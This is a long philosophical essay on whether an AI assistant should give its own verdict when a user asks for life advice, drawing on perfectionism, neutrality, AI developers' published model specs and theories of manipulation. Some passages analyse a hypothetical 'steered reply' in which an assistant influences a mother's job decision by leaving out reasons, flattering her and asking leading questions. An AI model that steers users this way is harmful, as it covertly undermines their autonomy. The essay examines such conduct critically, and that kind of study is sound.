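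Perfectionists need to answer the taxation objection, but it doesn't apply to a commercial assistant, since taxes don't pay for it. A public body could still use the same assistant coercively. A job centre, for example, might require unemployed people to consult it and cut the benefits of anyone who ignored its advice. The objection to coercion would then apply in full, however open the assistant was about its reasons.

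### Protecting agency and guiding choices

In his 1998 book *Liberalism, Perfectionism, and Restraint*, Wall distinguishes two things a government might do without force. It can protect people's agency, so that they decide well by their own standards, as when a law gives borrowers a week to cancel a loan. It can also guide people towards options it considers better, for example by subsidizing opera tickets so that they cost less than an evening at the casino.

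The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of government measures that protect agency. Every society surrounds its members with options and pressures, and some of the pressures have nothing to do with good reasons. A government that does nothing about these pressures accepts their effects. If it counteracts some of them, people will respond better to the reasons for and against their choices, and it may have protected their autonomy. Guidance is harder to defend in this way, because it assumes that some uses of freedom are more valuable than others. Perfectionists can answer that people's rights to make the important decisions that shape their lives do not forbid every government effort to promote the good.

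Rawls thought that people need self-respect, which includes a secure conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out. A state that ranks pursuits might shake that conviction. Wall suggests that merited self-respect may be what matters. On this view, a person has an interest in living a life that really is worthwhile, not just in feeling sure that it is.

The neutral reply to the woman mostly protects her agency, by listing the considerations and suggesting that she ask the company about the travel. The argued reply partly does so too, by telling her how old the children will be when the posting ends and what might change the advice. But its verdict also guides her, so the verdict needs a separate defence.

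### What carries over to an assistant

Some objections to perfectionist policies don't apply when an assistant gives advice. Waldron complains that subsidies manipulate people by changing what their options cost, but advice takes nothing from the user and makes neither choice more expensive. In Raz's terms, she has the same range of options after reading the argued reply as before it. The neutral reply may even have shown her an option she had missed, a version of the job with less travel.

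An assistant can also treat people as individuals, which is difficult for a state. Quong objects to perfectionism partly because governments can't usually make fine distinctions between citizens, so a policy that suits most people will be wrong for some. Mang replies that if the state has to choose between promoting human relationships and promoting solitude, it should choose relationships, because they are of great value to more people. An assistant advising a hermit doesn't need to go by what is good for most people, because it can ask him how he lives and tell him that solitude seems to suit him.

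But much of the case for perfectionist policy does not apply to an assistant's advice. Raz wants the state to act mainly because good options may disappear without public support. Both of the woman's options already exist, and neither will disappear if an assistant declines to recommend it. A subsidy also doesn't single anyone out, since it keeps the concert hall open and lets each person decide whether to go. None of the arguments that Raz, Chan and Wall give for subsidies shows that anyone should tell a particular woman to stay at home with her children.

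Mang's argument about fairness doesn't apply to AI assistants for another reason. Mang can judge a set of policies as a whole because a citizen who gains nothing from one may gain from the others. An assistant's advice can't be judged this way, because good suggestions about museums won't make up for persuading a user to turn down a job she should have taken.

Raz's theory also offers some support through its account of our duties to other people's autonomy. He thinks that, besides leaving people alone and providing options, we should help them develop the inner capacities that an autonomous life needs, including the ability to take in information and reason about it. An assistant that shows the woman a consideration she had overlooked, or an assumption she had not checked, does something close to this. So Raz's account gives the assistant a reason to include the explanations in the argued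 reply. It mainly permits the verdict, since an open verdict neither coerces nor manipulates her.

That permission still helps someone who defends the argued reply. If Raz is right that the usual wrongs against a person's independence are coercion and manipulation, a critic has to show that a verdict amounts to one of them, or find another wrong. The positive reason to give a verdict probably has to come from the user's request. She asked whether she should take the job, and she may find a judgment more useful than a list. A citizen who walks past a subsidised museum has made no such request, which is one reason the theory of subsidies has little bearing on the user's case.

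### When neither life is better

In 2010, Wall proposed a limit on perfectionism that applies more directly to promoting the good. If two ideals of the good life are open to a society's members, both have followers there, and there is no rational basis for ranking one above the other, the state should support both evenly, to the extent that it promotes the good at all. Wall calls this restricted neutrality. The state may still favour reasonable ideals over unreasonable ones and discourage bad ways of life. *Political perfectionism and spheres of state neutrality* also makes a perfectionist case for some state neutrality, so perfectionists and neutralists sometimes disagree less than their names suggest.

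Larmore holds that the state should not favor one ideal over another when reasonable people disagree about them. Wall's restricted neutrality depends instead on whether one ideal is better. The state may support the better ideal even if people disagree bitterly, but it should favor neither when neither is better, whether or not people are arguing about them.

When neither of two lives is better than the other, they may be equally good, or no common measure may apply to them. Raz describes a way to tell these cases apart. Suppose that neither the promotion nor staying at home is better, and the company then adds a week's holiday to its offer. The extra week improves the job, so if the two choices had been equal, the job would now be better than staying at home. If it still isn't better, the choices were never equal, and Raz calls them incommensurable. The test is hard to use in practice, because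 a person who can't say which choice is better may just not have worked it out yet.

A life devoted mainly to work and a life devoted mainly to family may be ideals that reason can't rank, but one of them may still suit the woman better. People differ in temperament and talent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a perfectionist can accept that they do best in different pursuits. If she had told the assistant that she dreads hotels and has never enjoyed managing people, it could advise her to decline without ranking the two lives.

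Timing can matter as well. The argued reply points out that the children will soon be older, whereas she may well get another offer. This is a good reason to decline even if family and work are of incomparable value, because she might then have these years at home and a senior post later. But if her company fills such a post about once in ten years, she may never get both, and the timing argument loses most of its force. The assistant is then relying mainly on how highly it values being close to small children. If it has no good grounds for ranking that above work she loves, it should withdraw its recommendation and tell her that it doesn't think either choice is better. It might write:

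> I don't think either choice is better. These years with your children would be very good, and so would doing this job well, and I can't find a measure that puts one above the other. Your children will have a loving parent at home either way, and you can manage without the extra money. So I don't think you're missing a right answer. I would still ask about less travel before you decide, because that version of the job looks better than the one they offered.

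Like the neutral reply, this one recommends neither choice, but the assistant still makes a value judgment by claiming that neither is better and explaining why. Someone who thinks that small children should always come first would disagree. The user can also reject the claim. If she accepts it, she can stop looking for a fact that would settle the matter and ask herself which of the two lives she wants. The assistant can still rank some of her options, since the same job with less travel is better for her than the job as offered.

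An assistant will often be unsure whether two options can be ranked at all, and it should tell the user so. If it says it is 65% confident that she should decline a job offer, she will probably take the other 35% as the chance that she should accept. But part of that 35% may be the chance that neither choice is better, in which case accepting would not be a mistake. She could reasonably care about that difference, especially if she already leans towards taking the job.

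Restricted neutrality is harder to follow than ordinary neutrality. An official who follows Larmore has to notice that reasonable people disagree, which is usually easy, while one who follows Wall has to judge correctly that neither ideal is better, and she may be biased towards one of them. An assistant that has picked up a strong preference for family life from its training may likewise see a clear answer where neither choice is better. Its developer could test for this bias by writing many pairs of stories in which the arguments for work and for family are about equally strong. If the assistant nearly always advised people to stay at home, it would be ranking the two lives, even if it gave a sensible reason each time.

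## What a neutral assistant does and whether abstaining shows respect

A developer that found such a bias might decide that its assistant should give no verdicts on how people should live. It would still have to choose what the assistant does instead, from at least four options.

The assistant can decline to answer, for instance by telling the woman that the decision is personal and she should talk it over with her family. It can survey the considerations on both sides, as the neutral reply does. It can reason only from her own values, by asking what matters most to her and working out which choice fits. Or it can keep its judgments to itself until someone asks. An assistant with this last policy would help her write an acceptance letter without comment, but it would have no reason to withhold its judgment on the question she asked.

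An assistant that reasons from her values may still make a recommendation, as it would if she had said nothing mattered more to her than these years with her children. This method works less well if she can't rank work and family herself, which may be why she asked.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, describes a mostly neutral assistant in detail. In the October 2025 version, the chapter "Seek the truth together" forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and stressing some viewpoints while leaving out others as steering. It also includes the bluntest form of abstention, refusing to discuss a controversial topic, because it thinks that a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo.

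By default, the assistant takes what OpenAI calls an objective point of view. It goes by the evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should, however, say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial because the assistant may stay neutral about things that some people consider immoral, but answers that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

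The Model Spec also gives its rules levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but objectivity is a user-level default, which users and developers may change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says they have to do so explicitly. The model may pick up a preferred tone from the way someone writes, but it shouldn't drift towards her opinions in the same way. A developer can build a chatbot that argues against affirmative action, and its users may not know that anyone changed the default. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use system messages (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) to compromise objectivity on purpose.

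OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The December 2025 version added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 version clarified what the model should do when a question rests on a false premise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision on October 29, 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). People can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks would please them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

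The revision also bears on reasoning from a user's own values. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its judgment for theirs. The model may point out that the harder choice would serve a user's deeper commitments and help her think this through, but it may not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Suppose the woman has complained to the assistant for months about office politics. It can remind her of those complaints, but if it told her that her own values rule out the job, it would be presenting a prediction as her judgment.

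### Asking for a side and asking for a judgment

The Model Spec's closest example to the promotion is about a break-up. A user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether she should end it. OpenAI approves a reply in which the assistant tells her "Only you can decide what's right for you" and suggests that she think back to when her feelings changed. It rejects one in which the assistant says yes because merely asking the question shows things are over. OpenAI objects that this answers the question for the user.

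But the rejected reply is bad advice by anyone's standards. The assistant knows nothing about the relationship and gives a reason that would apply to a great many marriages. A more useful example would compare the approved reply with one in which the assistant asked a few questions, offered a tentative view and explained what might be wrong with it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. The break-up example, though older, has the same problem.

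It is also unclear how the assistant would respond if the user said she knows the decision is hers and would still like an opinion. The objectivity rule gives way to explicit requests, but OpenAI put the break-up example in a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which is a root rule that users cannot override. That section tells the assistant to avoid "making decisions for them". Giving an opinion is different from making the decision, so the two rules are compatible on a generous reading, but OpenAI's note on the rejected reply suggests a stricter one.

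Users have more freedom to ask for an argument for a side they name. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its defaults, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recorded at the time. Under the October 2025 version, if a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the assistant to change his mind, the assistant must try. It should also write a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys if asked.

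When a user asks whether the assistant itself believes in affirmative action, in one approved reply it says it has no opinions and offers to present several perspectives. When another user insists that it must pick a side or he will be punished, it flips an imaginary coin. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, says the latest version of the rulebook lets the model take a side when asked. That could mean either arguing for a side someone else has chosen or giving its own judgment.

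The woman needs the second of these. She could ask for the best case for accepting and the best case for declining, and might learn a lot from reading them together. But she would still not know which case the assistant found stronger, which is roughly what she asked.

### The tobacco business plan

OpenAI's best-known example of withholding moral comment is a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the approved reply, the assistant starts on the plan and notes the heavy regulation and competition, while in the rejected reply it first lists ethical questions for the user to consider. OpenAI uses the example to illustrate intellectual freedom and being non-judgmental, and places it in a section on assuming good intentions.

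Cigarettes kill many of the people who buy them, so this is partly a question about harm to others, on which even neutralists may take a position. Still, the assistant seems right not to moralize. Anyone raising money to sell cigarettes has heard that smoking is deadly, and a list of ethical questions would give him no new information and very little argument. If he had missed something, such as a ban on the flavoured product he planned to sell, the assistant should tell him. The Model Spec supports this, since it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a form of lying.

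A reason-giving assistant could write the same plan. The founder didn't ask whether he should sell tobacco, and unsolicited advice raises a separate worry about paternalism. The two assistants would differ only if he asked for a moral opinion. The neutral one would then describe how people see the tobacco business, while the reason-giving one might say it thinks he should invest in something else, explain why, and still offer to help with the plan.

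In the March 2026 post, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI, developers and users have different degrees of authority, even when some people would disagree with the result. Its reason is that if it trained models to obey only instructions that served its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This is an argument about obedience. A model that refused to write the tobacco plan would deny the founder help because of a moral view held at OpenAI, and it would refuse every other founder who asked, whereas a model that gives its opinion and then writes the plan still helps him. OpenAI's reason counts against verdicts only if a company also adjudicates morality when it merely tells people what it thinks. That is somewhat plausible, because so many people would hear the same opinion from the same company.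 But widely read newspapers publish editorials every day, and few people accuse them of adjudicating morality.

OpenAI also can't avoid moral judgments by telling its models to abstain, because somebody has to decide which questions are open. The company decided that slavery is settled and euthanasia is not, and both are sensible moral judgments. The same post admits that what counts as helpful and safe depends on "inherently value-laden decision-making". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and describes a survey of over 1,000 people on how the company's models should behave. Surveying people is a better response than abstention because it gives people outside the company some say in which questions are treated as open.

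A company might also have reasons other than respect for keeping its assistant from offering value judgments. The preamble to the Model Spec lists maintaining OpenAI's licence to operate as one of three goals, and an assistant that tells people how to live will annoy some customers and alarm some politicians. A cautious reply may come from respect for the user or from fear of bad publicity, and the user can't tell which from reading it.

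### Larmore's retreat to common ground

Larmore's 1987 book *Patterns of Moral Complexity* contains a better argument for abstaining. He describes two people who disagree about one point but want to keep discussing the larger problem. Each should set aside the beliefs that the other rejects and retreat to common ground. They can then look for an argument from shared beliefs that settles the disputed point, or leave it alone and turn to a part of the problem where they are more likely to agree. As in his later work, they keep talking out of respect, even when one of them is strong enough to get his way without talking.

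Suppose the woman reads the argued reply and writes back that the assistant overstates how much it matters to be at home in these years. By Larmore's advice, the assistant should then stop relying on that judgment. It could argue from something they both accept, such as her remark that the family manages on what it earns now. Or it could stop ranking work against family and help her find out whether the company would cut the travel. Either would respect her more than restating the verdict in other words.

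But Larmore's advice to retreat applies only after the user has rejected an argued reply. When she first asks, she has rejected nothing, and the assistant doesn't know which views they share. So the advice gives no clear reason to withhold an argued reply in the first place. A neutralist could answer that the assistant knows in advance that many users rank work and family differently. That is true, but the assistant can ask this user how she ranks them.

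Larmore's two people may also keep trying to persuade each other, provided they start from beliefs they share. His retreat is therefore closer to reasoning from the user's own values than to listing considerations. An assistant that only lists considerations has turned to easier topics without first looking for an argument that might persuade the user.

His advice supports abstention most strongly when the disagreement is already plain. A devout user may ask how to keep the Sabbath with a new work schedule. An assistant that doubts the Sabbath matters shares no premise with the user on that point, but it doesn't need one to help with the schedule. If it gave its opinion of the Sabbath, it would reopen a question the user had set aside to solve a different one.

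### Sandel and Raz against abstaining

The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks that leaving people's convictions alone is a poor way to respect them. In a 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, he describes a liberal view that we respect our fellow citizens' moral and religious convictions by ignoring them for political purposes. He prefers a deliberative view, that we respect convictions by engaging with them, sometimes by challenging them and sometimes by listening and learning. He acknowledges that this may not bring people together, because someone who learns more about a doctrine may like it less.

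Sandel and Wall both write about respecting convictions, but Sandel recommends something closer to what Wall calls respect for rational powers. For Sandel, taking a conviction seriously means treating it as something that could be right or wrong and that deserves an answer.

The neutral reply does badly by this standard. The woman said that she loves her work, and the assistant replied that people weigh such choices differently, without responding to what she had said. If you told a close friend that you might give up a job you love, and she answered with a fair summary of what people in general think about careers, you would wonder whether she had been listening.

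But an assistant can engage with her reasoning without giving a verdict. It could ask what she loves about the work and whether the new job has more or less of it, since a promotion often means managing people who do the work one used to enjoy. It could also point out that she called the money unnecessary and then listed it first, which challenges her thinking without taking a side on the job. OpenAI seems to want something like this. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a balance between avoiding steering and giving critical feedback where appropriate. So Sandel gives a good reason to prefer an assistant that probes to one that recites considerations, but a weaker reason to prefer one that ends with its own view.

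In his 1990 article "Facing Diversity: The Case of Epistemic Abstinence", Raz questions whether anyone can abstain as thoroughly as some neutralists want. Rawls had hoped to present his theory of justice without claiming that it was true, so that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept it. Raz replies that anyone who recommends a theory of justice to a society is recommending it as sound. If the theory's merit is that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on it and live together in peace, then its supporters must think that peace and agreement are worth having, and they are claiming that at least this is true, even if they say they are abstaining.

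A neutral assistant is in a similar position. The neutral reply ends by telling the woman that it is up to her to judge how much each consideration counts. Plenty of people would dispute that, even though it sounds like staying out of the matter. Her children's father would be looking after them for most of three years, and many couples would say that a decision like this belongs to both of them. Someone from a more traditional family might say the grandparents should be involved too. OpenAI explains its rule against steering by saying that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", which is a claim about what matters in a human life that Raz could also have made.

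Abstention can still be coherent. Raz's argument succeeds against someone who wants to avoid every claim about value, but not against a marriage counsellor who firmly believes that couples should reach their own decisions and so won't tell them whether to divorce. She openly holds one value and keeps quiet about others for its sake, and OpenAI can describe its assistant in the same way.

It then has to show that silence serves autonomy better, even when someone asks for an opinion. People form many of their opinions by hearing what others think and deciding whether they agree, so an opinion with reasons attached can give them more to consider. The counsellor has a special reason for restraint, because either spouse could use her verdict against the other. An assistant advising one person about a job usually doesn't have that reason. The case for its silence depends on whether users would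 adopt its verdict instead of thinking for themselves, which is a question about how people respond to advice from machines.

### How a survey takes sides

Even when an assistant only surveys the considerations, it has to decide what to include, what to put first and how to describe it. These choices can matter a lot, as in one of OpenAI's examples, where a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. In the approved reply, the assistant says that adoption can save a life, though the dog's history may be uncertain, and that a reputable breeder offers known traits at a higher price. In the rejected reply, it calls adoption "often considered the better choice" and mentions puppy mills, commercial breeders that may put profit before the animals' welfare.

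The approved reply is more balanced in tone, but it leaves out puppy mills and compares shelters with reputable breeders, as if the user were sure to find one. For many people who care about animals, how breeders treat their dogs is the main issue. If the assistant had kept the even tone and added a sentence on how to recognise a bad breeder, some readers would have called the answer fairer, and others would have seen a push towards the shelter. Nobody can use a rule of balance to decide which readers are right without also judging how much the treatment of dogs matters.

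OpenAI's rule is to give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. That works for factual disputes, where wide acceptance among experts is a sign of truth, but less well for the promotion. Suppose four people in five think a parent of small children should turn down a job with so much travel. A proportionate survey would give that view four times the space, and the woman would read public opinion as if it were a list of reasons. Giving both views equal space would favour the minority. An assistant that reasoned from her values would avoid the problem because it would include whatever bears on what she cares about, however many other people care about it.

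Some of OpenAI's approved replies are plainly verdicts. A user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and the assistant says "Absolutely!" and praises the holiday as a chance to appreciate the country's freedoms. When another user asks whether it is all right that he and his wife enjoy reading erotica together, the assistant says this is perfectly fine as long as both are comfortable. Most readers will agree with both answers, but quite a few religious believers think the second is false, and they haven't reasoned carelessly. They dispute that the reading is permissible, so OpenAI wouldn't answer them by saying that the assistant only called it permissible and didn't recommend it. Where the assistant takes sides on private life, it tends to take the liberal view that adults may do as they like if nobody gets hurt.

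The neutral reply about the promotion is also slanted, though less obviously. It says that a lot would be "left to their father", which makes his care sound like a burden or a second best. "Their father would look after them most of the time" would state the same fact without that suggestion. The reply also asks which she would regret losing more, the job or the time at home. People often expect to regret lost time with their children, so the question may favour declining. Such wording would influence the reader even if the assistant didn't intend it to.

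Neutrality is still worth attempting. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that AI models can't be politically neutral but, as the full title of their paper indicates, they also offer a way to approximate neutrality. A referee can't make every decision perfectly either, but players still notice the difference between one who tries and one who has money on the match. Neutrality is best understood as a standard for how the assistant chooses what to say. It shouldn't pick a fact or a phrase because it helps one side. An answer can meet that standard and still sway someone, as any honest fact about the children's ages might.

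When an assistant surveys the considerations on a question, the user can't see how it chose them. If it argues openly for a view, she knows which way it leans and can discount for that. A slight lean in a survey comes without warning, and it may influence her more because the answer looks balanced. An assistant that deliberately used a neutral manner to hide an aim would be steering her, but even a well-meant survey may leave her less protected than an open opinion would.

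### Admitting to a leaning

In a 2024 post about Claude's character, Anthropic rejected training Claude to adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, which it saw as pandering. It also considered training in middle-of-the-road views, but concluded that these would still be one particular set of views. Having Claude say that it had no opinions on questions of value would make it seem more impartial than it was, because models pick up leanings during training, some of them unintended. Anthropic preferred to train Claude to be honest about the views it leaned towards, while staying open to others. *SpecEval* (2025) also lists open-mindedness among the traits that Anthropic trains into its models, but adds that "significant gaps remain" between what developers promise and what their models do.

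This directly challenges the approved reply in which OpenAI's assistant says that it has no opinions on affirmative action. It is hard to say whether a language model has opinions in the full sense, but if someone asked the model to choose a hundred times and it chose the same side ninety times, telling a user that it had no leaning would be misleading.

On politics, Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to OpenAI's position. In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic says that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should generally give balanced information. To test this, it gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political positions, and checks whether the model helps both sides equally well and acknowledges the arguments against each. A developer could do the same with the promotion by requesting the best case for each choice. If the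 case for staying at home were warm and detailed and the case for the job were full of caveats, the same model's survey would deserve some suspicion too. The test would not show whether both cases had left out something important.

An assistant can withhold a verdict without denying that it has a leaning. Doctors do this when a patient asks what they would choose and they say that they would rather hear from the patient first. The assistant might write:

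> I lean one way, but I'd like to hear more before I say which. What do you love about your work, and would the new job have more of it or less? Have you and the children's father talked about what three years of this would be like for him? If you want my view after that, I'll give it with my reasons, and you can tell me where I've gone wrong.

This is arguably the most respectful way to abstain, partly because it is temporary. The assistant has told her the truth about itself and shown interest in what she thinks, and she can have its verdict when she wants it. This reply would also correct the main fault of the argued reply, which was to advise her after a single message. She may still find it coy, and if she writes back that she has thought about little else for two weeks and wants an answer, the assistant has little reason to make her wait.

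## Where giving reasons ends and manipulation begins

When the assistant gives the woman its verdict, it is trying to influence her, and a critic could call that manipulation. Waldron's complaint that subsidies manipulate people is a similar charge, since it doesn't depend on force. He adds that officials who deliberately change what people's options cost also insult the citizen by treating her as "someone incapable of making independent moral decisions".

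George Sher replies that governments can't avoid influencing people in this way. Any tax code makes some ways of living cheaper than others, and a law against noise at night burdens drummers even if legislators didn't intend to discourage drumming. If every political arrangement shapes people's preferences and incentives by accident, Sher argues, a government does not reduce anyone's autonomy further by producing the same effects on purpose. Wall, who describes the exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this does not answer the objection that such influence is insulting, because that objection depends on the state acting intentionally.

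Sher's reply is also too quick about autonomy, because the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every use of it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man on his way to a job interview in a subway car so packed that everyone bumps into everyone else. He uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, and nobody would excuse him on the ground that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a surgeon has to describe the odds of an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. She can't avoid influencing them, but choosing the first wording to get a patient's consent is different from using it without thinking. An AI assistant that surveys the considerations about a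 job must also put something first, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the order most likely to persuade the user.

Quong takes a more exact version of the charge from Robert Nozick. One person manipulates another if he deliberately changes her situation to get her to make a choice she would not otherwise have made, and she would have preferred the situation as it was. Taxpayers would rather keep their money and decide how to spend it, so on this definition, taxing them to fund a subsidy manipulates them. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, replies on Raz's behalf that Quong assumes the taxpayers were entitled to all of that money. If they owe one another an adequate range of good options, as Raz believes, the tax only collects what they owe.

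Neither version applies to an assistant that gives reasons. Its advice leaves the woman's options as they were, and she asked for it, so she would not have preferred to go without it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, would reject the charge even against many open incentives. They imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She first argues that they would earn more commission because customers stay out longer on light evenings. When that fails, she offers overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and turn her down.

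But people can also manipulate each other with arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes Irving, who has tried and failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants. He could now exaggerate the advantages, dwell on something she is afraid of, or make her doubt her judgment so that she relies on his. He could do all of this while giving reasons. So the argued reply could manipulate the woman even though it gives reasons, and whether it does depends partly on what manipulation is.

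### Hidden influence, faulty states of mind and careless influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it, or if the manipulator has made it hard to notice by undermining assumptions that people can usually rely on. The manipulator must also intend to hide it. A manipulated person doesn't fully understand why she acted as she did, unlike a robbery victim, who knows exactly why he is handing over his wallet. Susser and colleagues argue that a person who knows someone is trying to influence her can weigh that fact along with everything else, and the decision remains hers.

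The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say how much an influencer has to reveal. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues say no, because any smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print them, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the smokers' guess would be wrong, and the influence would be hidden even though the pictures were in plain view.

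In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle defines manipulation as moving someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals. As Susser and colleagues summarise his theory, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator may deceive someone, tempt her or stir up a feeling that the facts don't warrant. The influence is judged by the ideals the influencer himself accepts, so a doctor who alarms a patient about a harmless mole is not manipulating her if he honestly believes it is dangerous. Anne Barnhill accepts most of this theory, but judges the influence by ideals that are objectively in the person's own interest. Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, keeps the central idea and defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake.

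Klenk's account starts with cases in which nothing is hidden. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, considers too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. The guilt trip is obvious, and Janice cancels. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. In their view, Mike coerced Janice if she could not resist, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason.

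Most people would say that Mike manipulated her, and Klenk agrees in *(Online) Manipulation*. He calls manipulation careless influence. In his view, someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing so. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. Klenk later changed "careless" to "indifferent" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because readers had pictured someone lazy when many manipulators plan with great care. He doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents often get young children to do things without trying to show them why, and he suspects this is often permissible.

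### Selected facts, flattery, profiles and leading questions

Susser and colleagues test Noggle's theory with a case in which the evidence is true but selected. Suppose you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree you shouldn't do, and your friends know that you worry about your weight. They post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, without telling you why, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that your friends manipulated you, because they covertly redirected your decision. It is hard to see how this counts as manipulation on Noggle's theory, since you have learned something true and now want what you had reason to want. Klenk's definition probably doesn't count it as manipulation either, if your friends chose the articles because the articles contain a good reason not to drink.

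You might be annoyed with these friends, but you would probably forgive them, partly because they left out little that would have changed your mind. The steered reply about the promotion is worse because it left out the children's father and the chance that no such job will come up again. A user who asks for advice assumes "a few things to think about" will include the main points on both sides. The assistant exploited that assumption, so its influence was hidden. The reply also led her to think the case for the job was weaker than it was, which makes it manipulation on Noggle's theory too, at least if the assistant knew better.

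Klenk's definition of manipulation works less well when an influencer leaves out reasons on one side. To avoid counting as manipulation, a method has to reveal reasons for what the influencer wants, but not reasons against it. An assistant that wants a user to decline an offer could choose each point because it is a genuine reason to decline, conceal every reason to accept, and still not count as manipulative. When someone has asked for advice, the definition should cover reasons on both sides.

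Flattery is a harder case for Susser and colleagues. Klenk describes a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in an expensive model. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden, so in their view a buyer who sees through the appeal has not been manipulated. Klenk objects that whether the salesman manipulates should depend on what he does, not on how alert the buyer is. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also describe manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A salesman who flatters every customer could be guilty of such a practice even if one of them noticed. But this answer doesn't cover flattery that everyone recognises and that works anyway.

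Telling the woman that her record is outstanding need not be flattery. If it is true, she gains a true belief that may bear on whether she will get another offer. On Noggle's theory, the praise is manipulative if the assistant makes her record sound better than the assistant believes it is. On Klenk's, it is manipulative if the assistant praises her because she will enjoy it and agree more readily, whether or not she learns anything about the job from it. The assistant comes close to this in the argued reply when it says that someone with her record may well get another offer. This is pleasant to hear and makes declining feel safer, and the assistant may have no evidence for it.

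Arguments tailored to a user's profile can be helpful or sinister. Suppose the woman mentioned months ago that her mother had worked away from home and that she had missed her badly. The assistant could write, "You told me once how much you missed your mother, and I wonder whether that matters here." Or it could fill its reply with images of children waiting at windows, without mentioning the earlier conversation. In the first case she can see where the argument comes from, and can answer that her childhood was different because nobody else was looking after her. In the second she would notice only that the reply had upset her.

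Susser and colleagues treat targeting as something that makes manipulation worse, but not as part of its definition. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* puts more emphasis on targeting, describing online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits people's weaknesses in making decisions. On Noggle's theory, mentioning the children at the windows is manipulation if the assistant is stirring up more guilt than it thinks the situation deserves. Klenk would ask why the assistant tailored its argument. A good teacher also chooses examples to suit the pupil, but she does so to help the pupil understand.

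Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children and knows exactly why she is seeing the advertisements, yet she begins to doubt her decision. On the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated her, which seems wrong to Klenk. The example also casts doubt on the claim that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other fact, since the advertisements affect Zaire even though she understands how they work.

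A leading question can influence someone openly. When a teacher asks whether a triangle could really have two right angles, the pupil knows which answer the teacher wants and works out why. The steered reply asks, "Who will she call for when she wakes at night?" A tired mother may take this as a neutral prompt to think, in which case the influence is hidden. Whether the question also introduces a mistake depends on what it leads her to believe or feel. It may usefully remind her that a two-year-old might well call for her mother at first. But it also suggests that nobody will come, although the child's father will be in the next room. On Klenk's account, the question is manipulative if the assistant chose it for its effect and would have asked it even if it had shown the mother nothing relevant.

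The accounts disagree most about influence that is hidden but accurate, like the friends' articles, and influence that is open but exerted without regard for reasons, like Mike's guilt trip. Only Susser and colleagues clearly count the articles as manipulation. Klenk counts the guilt trip as manipulation, but Susser and colleagues don't. Noggle's theory counts it only if Mike makes Janice feel guiltier than he thinks she should, and in Barnhill's telling Mike thinks her extreme guilt is appropriate.

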